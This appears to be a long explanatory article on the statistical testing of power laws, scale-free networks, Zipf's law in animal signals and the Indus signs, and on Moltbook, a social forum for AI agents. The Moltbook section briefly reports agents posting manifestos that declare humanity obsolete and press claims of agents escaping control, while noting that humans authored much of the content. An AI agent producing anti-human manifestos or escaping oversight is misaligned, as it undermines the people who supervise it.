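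Other distributions fit the ten values about as well. The best-fitting power law makes them about 19 times as probable as the best-fitting exponential does, but Vuong's test gives a p-value of 0.28 because the difference depends on a single observation, the 40. Without it, the exponential fits slightly better. A log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.69, then restricted to values above 1, fits slightly better than the power law even with all ten values, making them about 1.2 times as probable.

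Ten values give a rough exponent but almost no information about the distribution's shape. Even a hundred may be too few, because in simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to about 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential distribution typically passed as power laws.

### Twenty-four published power laws

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets for which someone had suggested a power law, and rejected the power law for seven: the sizes of web downloads, earthquakes, wildfires and large fortunes, the numbers of visits and links to websites, and a bacterium's metabolic network. Some of their exponents also differed from published ones. For citations of scientific papers, earlier studies had reported 2.5 and 2.9, and the new estimate was 3.16 ± 0.06.

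The comparison with the log-normal was much less favourable to power laws. In 18 of the 24 cases, one of them borderline, the test could not distinguish between the two distributions. It favoured the log-normal in five cases and the power law only for web downloads, where the power law had already failed the previous step. So none of the 17 data sets that had passed that step significantly favoured a power law over a log-normal.

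| Data set | Values in the tail | alpha | p-value of the power law | Power law or log-normal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | Undecided |
| US city populations | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | Undecided |
| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 2.09 | 0.63 | Log-normal |
| Largest US fortunes | 302 | 2.3 | 0.00 | Undecided |
| Web downloads | 6,794 | 2.48 | 0.00 | Power law |
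| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | 1.64 | 0.00 | Log-normal |

Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law as "good" in only one case, the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The power law easily passed the plausibility test, clearly beat the exponential and two other alternatives, and did not improve significantly with a cut-off. The rating is somewhat generous, because the comparison with the log-normal had a p-value of 0.69 and so could not distinguish the two distributions. Word frequency was just the only one of the 17 data sets for which that comparison leaned towards the power law. The fit also covers only words that occur at least seven times, about 16% of the different words in the book. Random typing and simple repetition also approximate this power law, the best supported in the collection.

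The exact shape of a distribution matters for extrapolation. Two distributions that agree over the observed range of earthquake sizes can give very different chances of an earthquake larger than any on record.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

The largest argument over these tests is about networks. A node's degree is its number of links, and a network is usually called scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Barabási and Albert reported this pattern in three networks in 1999 and explained it by preferential attachment. They argued that the pattern was universal, and within a few years many other researchers had reported scale-free networks.

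Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Many of these networks have more than one set of degrees. On the web, for example, a page has both incoming and outgoing links. Broido and Clauset therefore split each data set into simple networks with one set of degrees each, discarded those that were too sparse or too dense, and ran the procedure on the remaining 3,662. Since researchers use "scale-free" in stricter and looser senses, they defined several levels of evidence:

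| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative beats the power law in at least half of the simple networks | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law is plausible (p of at least 0.1) in at least half | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with alpha between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% |
| Strongest | As Strong in at least 90%, and as Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% |
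| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. A log-normal fitted as well as the power law or better in 88% of the data sets. Even the exponential, which has no heavy tail, fitted better than the power law in 41% of them and worse in 33%. Of the technological networks, 28% reached at least the Strong level, but no social network did.

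The sample and the criteria are both open to challenge. Fungal and slime-mould networks make up 28% of the data sets, and a power law is unlikely in them because they grow in physical space. Without them, the Strongest share rises only from 4% to 5%, but the Weakest share rises from 29% to 40%. The requirement that most of a data set's simple networks pass is also demanding. In a directed network grown by preferential attachment, the incoming links can follow a power law while every node has the same number of outgoing links. When Broido and Clauset accepted a data set if just one of its simple networks passed, the Strongest share rose from 4% to 18%, which is still far from universal.

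The paper caused an argument as soon as the preprint appeared in January 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks*, network scientists largely accepted the statistics but disagreed about what they meant. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces the disagreement to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers use the word for a property of the finite network they are studying, while others use it for the limit that a network would approach if it kept growing by the same rules. In the second sense, a small network could fail the test now and pass it later. Holme suggests keeping both concepts under separate names. Some well-known results hold only in the limit, such as the result that epidemics need no minimum infectiousness to spread on networks with an alpha below 3, but real data are always finite. Holme also endorses the view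 that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than whether a power law fits it.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, objected to the definition. They compare looking for pure power laws in real networks to expecting Newton's laws to give perfect results on an Earth with friction. Even the preferential-attachment model does not produce a pure power law, only a power-law tail. They therefore allow

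p(x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−alpha)

where ℓ is any function that changes more and more slowly as x grows. The logarithm is an example: doubling x raises ln x by 10% at x = 1,000 and by 5% at x = 1,000,000. They then applied three estimators that are known to converge on the right exponent under this broader definition. A set of degrees counted as a power law if all three gave an alpha below 5, a limit that they call arbitrary.

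Voitalov and colleagues tested 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes each. Among the 35 undirected networks, 49% had power-law degrees. Among the 49 directed ones, 24% had them for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one of the two. They conclude that scale-free networks are not rare, but note that their figures are not directly comparable with Broido and Clauset's.

Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite data set can confirm or refute that a network meets the broader definition. They give the example of a network in which the chance that a new node links to an existing one rises slightly faster than in proportion to the existing node's degree. In the limit of infinite size, the degrees do not follow a power law, but with suitable settings they look like a clean one until the network has about 10^17 nodes, far more than any real network has. The broader definition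 therefore makes the claim that a network is scale-free easier to defend but less informative.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tests whether a network's deviations from a power law could be due to its finite size. It compares the network with smaller random samples of its own nodes to see whether the deviations change with size as the theory of finite systems predicts. Many of the networks it examines pass, and it concludes that they are inherently scale-free.

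These replies give good reasons to accept impure power laws, but they do not show that the pattern is universal, as originally claimed. About half of the undirected networks do not qualify as scale-free even under the broader definition. The disagreement is mostly about how far a network should be able to deviate from a power law and still be called "scale-free".

### Dependent data and very large samples

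Corral and Deluca (2013) point out in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* that the testing procedure sometimes rejects simulated data that do have a power-law tail. They attribute these failures mainly to how it selects the range of values to fit, and propose a different criterion.

*Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) raises a more general problem. The procedure multiplies the probabilities of the individual observations, which is correct only if the observations are independent, and they seldom are. Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, grammar restricts which word can follow another, and in the AI systems that researchers have fitted in the same way, agents reply to each other's posts. A hundred closely related observations contain less information than a hundred independent ones, so they stray further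 from the true curve, and the test counts the extra deviation as evidence against the law.

Gerlach and Altmann generated sequences of 100,000 values that followed a power law exactly in the long run, but each value depended on the one before. The standard test rejected the power law almost every time. Two values had to be about 407 steps apart to be effectively independent, so each sequence was equivalent to about 245 independent observations (100,000 / 407). When they shuffled the data and tested random subsets of up to 245 values, the false rejections fell to the intended 5%.

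Gerlach and Altmann then applied this remedy to four real data sets, all of which fail the standard test. One is a list of 59,555 Californian earthquakes, used to test the Gutenberg–Richter law, a power law in the energy released. The data would justify rejecting the law only if earthquakes about 100 events apart, or some 20 days, were independent. They estimate that the dependence lasts for about 791 events, so the rejection is not justified. The result for word frequencies in *Ulysses* was uncertain. The network of links between the large subnetworks of the internet, a standard example of a scale-free network, still failed after the correction. Dependence can therefore explain some rejections, but not all of them.

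The correction shrinks the sample, and tests on small samples rarely reject anything. Gerlach and Altmann stress that failing to reject a law never confirms it. Dependence in the data also makes the usual error margins on alpha too narrow, and Gerlach and Altmann expect it to make comparisons between distributions less certain. That would weaken both Broido and Clauset's rejections of power laws and their figures for the log-normal, but it wouldn't turn either into evidence for a power law.

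Very large samples create the opposite problem. Altmann observes that they invariably make deviations from a statistical law significant, because no real process follows an idealised formula exactly. In the table by Goldstein and colleagues, a tenth of samples drawn from a true power law exceed a D of 0.058 with 100 values, 0.019 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 10,000. A real deviation of one percentage point would therefore usually go undetected with 1,000 values but lead to rejection with 10,000, although the law describes both samples equally well.

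A rejection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the deviation, as is a pass without knowing the size of the sample. Large samples can still pass, as the telephone data did with more than 100,000 values in the tail, even though a log-normal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted significantly better. For large samples, comparing distributions is more informative than testing whether one of them is exactly right.

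### From shape to mechanism

Even if a data set passes every step and the power law fits better than every alternative, the result establishes only the shape of the distribution, not the process that produced it. Both sides of the network dispute agree on this. Broido and Clauset call the degree distribution a weak guide to the mechanism behind a network because it places few constraints on the rest of the structure. Voitalov and colleagues go further, saying that inferring the mechanism from the degrees alone is impossible in principle because completely different ways of growing a network can produce exactly the same degrees. To find out whether preferential attachment built a particular network, researchers need other data, such as a record of which nodes gained links as it grew.

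## Whale song and the Indus signs as tests for language

Researchers have tried to detect one capability, language, from statistics alone. Biologists cannot ask a dolphin what its whistles mean, and nobody can read the inscriptions that the Indus civilisation left in what is now Pakistan and north-western India around 4,000 years ago. Researchers therefore counted how often each whistle or sign occurs and which ones follow which, and compared the results with human language. Their conclusions depended heavily on what else they compared the whistles and signs with.

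### Dolphin whistles and dice

In 1999, the biologist Brenda McCowan and two colleagues reported that the whistles of bottlenose dolphins follow Zipf's law. In *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis* (2005), Suzuki, Buck and Tyack objected that rolling a die could produce the same law. If a six marks the end of a "word", the rolls 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 give the words 152 and 32435. This is random typing with five letters and a space bar pressed one time in six, which gives an s of about 1.11. Zipf's law alone therefore cannot show that dolphins communicate.

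McCowan and the linguist Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho answered by looking for properties that dice rolls lack, such as a link to what is happening at the time. *A Law of Word Meaning in Dolphin Whistle Types* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan, 2009) used recordings of 17 captive dolphins, with notes on what each animal was doing when it whistled. The data covered 116 types of whistle and 15 contexts, such as swimming with the mother or playing with an object. Of the 1,740 possible pairs of whistle type and context, 51 occurred significantly more often than expected and 7 significantly less often.

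The count of 51 is weak evidence by itself. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce up to 87 such pairs, although the expected number is lower because many whistle types were too rare to pass the test. It is better evidence that four dolphins shared one pairing of whistle and context, which Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan estimate would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. However, they assume for this estimate that each dolphin picks its pairings from all 1,740 with equal probability. Some whistles and contexts are much more common than others, so coincidences are probably more likely than they estimate.

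More frequent whistles were also linked to more contexts, much as common words tend to have more meanings. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since there is more data on frequent whistles and so more chances for the test to find a significant link. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan caution that dolphins might share a habit by imitating each other without trying to communicate, and that an animal that produces a whistle in a certain context may not be able to infer the context from hearing it.

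A later paper by Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan, *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences*, looked at the order of the whistles. It measured how much information one whistle carries about the whistles that follow it, and compared the result with ten million shuffled versions of each dolphin's recordings. In 7 of 16 dolphins, a whistle carried significant information about the next one, compared with about one dolphin expected by chance. The links reached back two whistles with one method of shuffling and four with another. The data set is small (about 1,400 whistles in 419 sequences), but dice are no longer a plausible explanation, because each word from a die is independent of the one before. The same is true of Simon's model of repetition.

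A sequence that dice rolls can't explain may still be something other than language. Music and DNA also have correlations between distant elements, as the same paper notes. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan conclude only that the more statistical properties an explanation has to reproduce, the fewer candidates remain.

### Humpback song and the copying experiments

Whale song poses an extra problem because it is a continuous stream of sound, and nobody knows where its units begin and end. In *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025), Arnon, Kirby and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants. Babies seem to find words by tracking how likely one sound is to follow another, which is called the transitional probability. Few syllables can follow "pre" in English, but almost anything can follow "pretty", so the probability of the next syllable tends to drop at the end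 of a word. Arnon and colleagues cut eight years of humpback recordings from New Caledonia wherever the transitional probability dipped, then counted how often each resulting unit occurred.

The counts from whale song closely followed Zipf's law. Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* reports that 1,000 shuffled versions of the data were far from following it. Shuffling keeps the individual sounds but destroys their order, so the comparison shows that the pattern depends on that order. It does not distinguish language from other ordered sequences, such as music, which also follows Zipf's law.

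The researchers don't claim to have found language. In Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025), co-author Ellen Garland, a whale-song specialist, says, "Whale song is not a language; it lacks semantic meaning." She adds that it is an open question whether the whales notice the units at all. Humpbacks also do not seem to recombine the units to express new ideas, as people do with words.

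Arnon and colleagues propose that the pattern comes from learning. Humpbacks learn their songs from each other, as children learn language from adults, and a sequence with a few very common units is easier to learn. Over many generations of learners, songs and languages would drift towards this pattern. Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, had already tested this idea on people, using meaningless sequences.

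Arnon and Kirby ran an experiment that resembled the electronic game Simon. Each participant watched 12 flashes in four colours, tried to repeat the sequence by pressing buttons, and did this for 60 sequences. The participants were arranged in six chains of ten people. The first person in each chain copied random sequences, and each later person copied the previous person's attempts, errors included. Arnon and Kirby then cut the sequences into units with a rule like the one for whale song. In one sequence, the probability of the next colour fell from 0.35 to 0.13, a ratio of 0.37. They placed a boundary there because the ratio was below their threshold of 0.425. Only 5% of the ratios in the random sets were below that threshold.

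At the start, almost every unit occurred only once. By the end, the most common units occurred five to ten times as often as the rarest, the curve was closer to Zipf's law, and people made fewer errors. Arnon and Kirby suggest a rich-get-richer process, similar to Simon's model, in which a chance repetition makes a unit slightly more familiar, so the next person is more likely to reproduce it.

Wolters, Kirby and Arnon (2025), in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, repeated the experiment online with 100 people in ten chains, using sets of 30 sequences. The share of a sequence that people got wrong fell from 43% to 28%. A straight line fitted to the logarithmic plot of frequency against rank accounted for 9% of the variation in the random sets and 53% in the last generation. A power law eventually fitted better than a uniform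 or an exponential distribution, but Wolters and colleagues did not compare it with a log-normal, the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

The resulting distribution was also far from a full Zipf curve. Its entropy, the average information per unit, was 5.49 bits in the last generation, which had about 48 different units. The entropy would be 5.58 bits if all 48 were equally common, and about 4.6 bits under Zipf's law with s = 1. The experiments therefore show that small sets of sequences can move towards Zipf's law without having any meaning.

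Two other "laws of language" have similar limits as tests for language. One is that common elements tend to be shorter, and the other, Menzerath's law, is that longer wholes have shorter parts. *Scientific American* describes a separate study in which Mason Youngblood found both in whale vocalisations. Wolters and colleagues also found the first in their colour sequences, although the participants were not communicating with anyone. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan mention that Menzerath's law also holds for genomes, because species with more chromosomes tend to have shorter ones.

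### Birdsong

If learning produces the pattern, other animals that learn their songs should show it too. Kirby, Arnon and colleagues tested this on Bengalese finches in a paper published in August 2026, which *Do Birds Learn Like Babies?* (Steigman, 2026) summarises. They cut a few hundred samples of song at unlikely transitions, and the frequencies of the resulting units again closely followed Zipf's law. *Birdsong shows patterns similar to human language* (University of Edinburgh) reports that the pattern was already there in the birds' earliest attempts at singing. The team takes this as a sign that the pattern emerges naturally as part of learning, but a pattern with a simpler cause would also be there from the start.

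In Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language*, Richard Futrell, a computational linguist who was not involved in the research, says "there are a million different things that can give rise to Zipf's law." He still thinks the researchers are gradually building a case for a connection with learning.

People, humpbacks and finches all learn their signals, so finding the pattern in all three tells us how common it is among learners. The likelihood ratio for learning also depends on how common the pattern is among animals that inherit their calls, as scientists think frogs and dogs do. If the same method found Zipf-like units in most inherited calls, the three positive results would be weak evidence of learning. If it rarely did, they would be good evidence of learning, but still not of language.

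### The Indus signs and conditional entropy

The Indus civilisation flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE. About 4,000 of its inscriptions survive, mostly on seals, small tablets and pottery. They average about five signs and never have more than 17 on a single surface. Estimates of the number of different signs start at about 400. No known text gives the same content in a readable script. Most scholars had assumed that the signs were writing, but in 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they were religious or political symbols. They pointed out that the texts are short, lack long repeated phrases and contain many signs that occur only once.

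Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, responded with a statistical comparison. They accepted that the frequencies of single signs cannot separate language from other systems, even though the Indus signs fit a generalised form of Zipf's law very well. They looked instead at pairs of neighbouring signs, using conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next sign is once the current one is known:

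C = −Σᵢ P(i) · Σⱼ P(j|i) · log P(j|i)

P(i) is the share of all signs that are sign i, and P(j|i) is the probability that the sign right after sign i is sign j. The inner sum gives the uncertainty about which sign follows a given sign, and the outer sum averages it over all signs. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if they are natural logarithms.

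Suppose a system has only two signs, A and B. If they always alternate, the current sign determines the next one and C is 0. If a fair coin decides each sign, C is 1 bit. If each sign repeats the previous one 90% of the time, the uncertainty after either sign, and therefore C, is −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. A biased coin that gives A 90% of the time leads to the same calculation and the same C, although the current sign has no influence on the next one.

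| How the next sign arises | Entropy of single signs (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B always alternate | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats the previous sign 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 |
| Biased coin, 90% A | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Rao and colleagues calculated the conditional entropy of 1,548 lines of Indus text containing about 7,000 signs. They compared it with that of Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit and English, and with that of human DNA, bacterial proteins and a Fortran computer program. They also included two artificial extremes, one in which any sign could follow any other with equal probability and one in which each sign had only one possible successor. The Indus signs fell among the natural languages, below DNA and proteins and above Fortran. Rao and colleagues concluded that this made the signs more likely to represent language. Physics Today's headline,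 *Statistically speaking, Indus script is a language* (2009), made a much stronger claim.

### The missing comparisons

Within days, the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in *That Word Does Not Exist In Any Language* (2009) that the paper does not show that only language has this pattern. Two extreme artificial systems lacked it, but almost anything neither completely random nor completely rigid will fall between them.

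Shalizi then looked for a counterexample. The first attempt worked like the biased coin, but with many symbols, each 7.5% rarer than the one before. Independent draws from this list gave a similar curve, but they did not reproduce the gap found in the Indus signs and real languages, where conditional entropy is well below the entropy of single signs. Shalizi added a second set of symbols and made the sequence stay in the same set 99% of the time. Knowing the current symbol now helped to predict the next one, and the gap appeared. Shalizi compares this to characters in comic books, who tend to appear with others from the same series. The simulations matched the general shape of the curves but not the exact values for the Indus signs.

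Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, answered similar criticism from Sproat. They say that they never claimed the similarity was proof, only that it adds inductive support to other evidence. They list seven further properties that the Indus signs share with scripts:

- The signs stand in lines.
- The lines have a direction, usually from right to left.
- Extra marks modify some signs, and some signs merge.
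- Sign frequencies follow a generalised form of Zipf's law.
- Certain signs prefer the start or end of a text.
- The signs appear on many kinds of object.
- Inscriptions found abroad use the same signs in a different order.

They argue that a non-linguistic system might have any one of these properties, but that it would be highly unusual for one to have them all. They also extended the entropy calculation from pairs to blocks of up to six signs, and the Indus texts again fell close to natural languages. They add that the artificial counterexamples do not reproduce this result for longer blocks.

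They illustrate their reasoning with an animal in a dark jungle. If you see stripes, you should become more confident that it is a tiger, even though it could be a zebra and you have not checked whether antelopes and elephants have stripes. This is right, but how much more confident you should become depends on how common stripes are among the other animals, which you have not checked. If one animal in ten is a tiger and half of the others have stripes too, the probability of a tiger rises only from 10% to 18%. Finding several shared properties does not solve this problem, because the properties are not independent. For example, a fixed order of slots on a seal would produce a reading direction and also make certain signs more common at the start or end.

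Sproat (2014), in *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems*, carried out the missing check. Sproat and several assistants assembled seven collections of real symbols that do not record speech:

- Signs on pottery and other objects from the prehistoric Vinča culture of south-eastern Europe
- Symbols carved by the Picts of early medieval Scotland
- Symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, known as kudurrus
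- Figures on totem poles
- Painted stars on barns in Pennsylvania
- Icons from five-day weather forecasts
- Asian emoticons

Sproat compared the non-linguistic systems with fourteen written-language samples, from Sumerian to Korean. Chinese had the lowest conditional entropy and the kudurrus had the highest, and linguistic and non-linguistic systems were mixed together in between. The Indus signs fell in the middle, as they had for Rao and colleagues, but this time non-linguistic systems fell there too. Sproat also generated 3,373 fake Indus texts by drawing signs at random according to their frequency. Their conditional entropy was higher than that of most systems but close to that of some real languages.

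The kudurrus are the clearest example of how an assumed comparison can mislead. Rao and colleagues treated them as the model for a rigid system because the gods' symbols follow a rough hierarchy. They expected the kudurrus' entropy to be near the bottom of the range, but it was at the top. Small samples inflate the estimate, and the kudurru collection has only 939 symbols. When Sproat tested this effect on Arabic headlines, 100 lines gave a higher entropy than 10,000, but not by enough to explain the whole kudurru result.

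The comparison also depends on what counts as a sign. Rao and colleagues counted each of DNA's four bases as a sign, which gave DNA a high relative entropy. Sproat compares this to dividing English into the zeros and ones of its computer encoding. This choice may partly explain the distance between DNA and language on the chart.

Two other measures did separate Sproat's linguistic and non-linguistic collections well, and both put the Indus signs on the non-linguistic side. One was a modified version of an earlier measure, and the other was a new measure of how often signs repeat next to each other. But Sproat found that both work largely because they track average text length. They could misclassify a real script that survives only in short labels, so they are not strong evidence against language either.

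### Matching several measures at once

A single measure is easy to match by accident, so a natural remedy is to require a system to match several. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) applied this idea to 1,916 Indus inscriptions, using four measures that correspond to the arguments of Farmer, Sproat and Witzel: the average length of a text, the number of phrases that recur in different texts, the share of signs that occur only once, and how strongly common signs are concentrated in certain positions. For comparison, Nair wrote two programs to generate non-linguistic texts, one imitating heraldic emblems and the other administrative codes, and also used seven real symbol systems.

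| System | Texts | Average length | Signs occurring once | Position preference (0 to 1) | Repeated five-sign phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus signs | 1,916 | 4.4 | 33% | 0.15 | 43 |
| Heraldic descriptions | 51,999 | 5.6 | 0% | 0.15 | 7,439 |
| Pictish symbols | 233 | 3.6 | 45% | 0.16 | 3 |
| Kudurrus | 65 | 14.4 | 23% | 0.10 | 35 |
| Totem poles | 312 | 5.7 | 72% | 0.10 | 18 |
| Barn stars | 285 | 3.3 | 13% | 0.05 | 4 |
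| Early Mesopotamian accounts | 6,304 | 11.7 | 45% | 0.02 | 513 |
| Weather icons | 10,142 | 5.0 | 6% | 0.02 | 0 |

Heraldry has the same position preference as the Indus signs and a similar text length, so it would have looked like a match on either measure alone. No system matches on all four measures, and neither do Nair's programs. The heraldic program differed from the Indus texts on every measure, and the administrative one had too many signs that occur only once and too strong a preference for certain positions.

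Requiring several matches is a better test than Rao and colleagues' original one, but Nair's version has weaknesses. The number of repeated phrases and the share of rare signs both depend on the size of the collection, and these collections range from 65 to 51,999 texts. In the heraldic program's output, about 10% of signs occur only once and the position preference is 0.08, while the values for real heraldic descriptions are 0% and 0.15. Real heraldic descriptions would therefore seem to fail the comparison with the program too, so a mismatch with it is poor evidence that a system is not heraldic.

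The most important weakness of Nair's comparison is that it includes no known writing system. Rao and colleagues had too few non-linguistic systems to know how often such systems resemble language. Nair has more of them, but without known scripts the comparison cannot show whether real writing would match the Indus signs any better. Any collection will look unique if others must match it closely on enough measures. Nair does not claim to have settled the question and accepts that a better-tuned non-linguistic model might match the Indus signs on all four measures.

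### An invented sign system

*On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) describes a system of that kind, although for a different set of measures. The system, SIGIL, is a program that writes seal inscriptions for an imaginary administration. An inscription may name a god, a guild, a rank and a list of goods, and end with an emblem that validates the seal. Every sign has a meaning, but none stands for a sound or a word.

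SIGIL's 3,000 main texts average 4.6 signs. Their conditional entropy is 3.61 nats, which falls between the values for English letters (2.42) and English words (3.92). Other researchers had used an entropy-based rule to argue that Pictish symbols are writing, and the same rule classifies SIGIL as a syllabic script. SIGIL also has close counterparts to all seven of the properties that Rao and colleagues listed. Its signs stand in lines that usually run from right to left, some of them merge, and their frequencies follow the generalised Zipf's law with an exponent of 2.57, compared with 2.59 for the Indus signs. Certain signs tend to appear at the start or end of a text. The texts are found on seals, clay sealings and pots, and those from a distant trading post have their signs in an unusual order.

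The combination that Rao and colleagues considered highly unusual is therefore possible without language. SIGIL cannot show how unusual it is, because Raghavendra designed the program with the published statistics in mind. Raghavendra says that the result does not provide a likelihood ratio. To estimate one, someone would need to measure the same properties in a representative range of scripts and of real non-linguistic systems.

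Raghavendra also tested a method of decipherment, prompted by a recent claim that the Indus texts are Sanskrit. A program assigned a letter to each SIGIL sign, searching for the assignment that split the most texts into dictionary words. It made 83% of the texts readable as English, 88% as Sanskrit and 68% as Tamil, although the texts are in none of these languages. Random assignments made only 6% to 9% readable, so a researcher who compared the results with chance alone would have wrongly concluded that all three decipherments had succeeded.

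Other checks exposed the failure. The figures fell to 74%, 61% and 44% on texts that the program had not used to choose the letters. With looser rules for Sanskrit, they stayed above 93% even on new texts. But when Raghavendra repeated that search on six resampled versions of the collection, the six solutions agreed on only 9% of the signs, even though each made more than 93% of the texts readable.

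Researchers can run experiments on communication between AI agents but not on the Indus civilisation. Raghavendra instead demands predictions that a wrong reading would be unlikely to get right. A proposed decipherment should fix the value of each sign in advance, work on inscriptions its author has not used, fit one language clearly better than others, and predict facts that archaeologists can check. Computer-aided work on Ugaritic and Linear B, two ancient scripts that scholars can already read, has met similar standards.

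## The AI agents of Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, reply to posts and comments, and vote them up or down. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) quotes the site's motto: "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe."

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers so that a language model can carry out tasks for them. A scheduler called the heartbeat activates the agent at regular intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

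Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, promoting a mock religion called Crustafarianism and posting manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. *Moltbook* (Pereira, 2026) mentions comparisons with Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Le Monde Informatique's *Quand les agents IA échappent au contrôle* presented the episode as a case of agents escaping control.

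According to Li, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and a security flaw allowed anyone to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. These early findings made it unclear whether the agents were really interacting and how much of the content came from people.

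### Eight months of posts and comments

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) is the largest statistical study of Moltbook. It covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026, written by about 185,000 agents (12% of those registered). De Marzo and colleagues first removed 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded with comments. These were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

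Many of the remaining patterns resemble those on human platforms:

| Relation | Exponent on Moltbook | Exponent on human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of comments per post (alpha) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Distribution of posts per submolt (alpha) | 1.54 | Not given |
| Distribution of subscribers per submolt (alpha) | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Direct replies against total comments | 1.03 | About 1 (Reddit) |
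| Upvotes against total comments | 0.79 | About 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth in comments against a post's age | −1.23 | About −1 (Twitter) |

The result in the first row depends on the period studied. In the launch phase, the tail of the comment distribution was consistent with a pure power law with an alpha of about 2.0. Over the full eight months, a log-normal or a power law with a cut-off fits better. The larger sample may explain part of the difference, but the site also changed. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, so the full data set combines a short burst with a long decline. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that some of the early regularities were temporary.

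The researchers also checked a pattern that could easily be mistaken for a sign of criticality. For discussions with at least 25 comments, they measured the depth (the longest chain of replies) and the width (the largest number of comments on any one level), and divided both by √n, where n is the number of comments. A plot of these two scaled values against each other on logarithmic axes had a slope of −0.97, so depth times width was roughly proportional to n.

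A critical branching process, in which each comment draws one reply on average, has the same property. Discussions in such a process are at the point between dying out quickly and growing without limit, and their depth and width both grow as n^0.5, where n is the number of comments. De Marzo and colleagues measured the two separately on Moltbook and found that depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. Going from 25 to 100 comments should double both in a critical process, but on Moltbook depth increases by about 15% and width by a factor of 4.6.

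The slope of nearly −1 results mostly from arithmetic. If 25 comments reply directly to the post, the depth is 1, the width is 25 and their product is 25. With 100 direct replies, the product is 100. Both discussions lie exactly on the line, even though no agent has replied to another agent's comment.

### Replies, reciprocity and duplicates

Two other studies examined more closely whether the agents hold conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, with 6,159 agents and 115,031 comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 40 days, with about 120,000 agents and 6.7 million comments. Holtz found a heavy tail in the agents' activity, with an alpha of 1.70, but notes that heavy tails also arise without any social interaction.

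| Measure | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median time to the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Comments that receive no reply | 93.5% | Not given |
| Discussions with only direct replies to the post | Not given | 85.6% |
| Authors who never comment under their own post | Not given | 91.4% |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |

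Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that are returned. If agent A has replied to B, the link is reciprocal only if B has also replied to A at some point. Li calculated a third value, 1.1%, from comments on posts alone, while Holtz also counted replies to comments. Reciprocity depends on the definition and the period, so none of these values is the single correct one for Moltbook.

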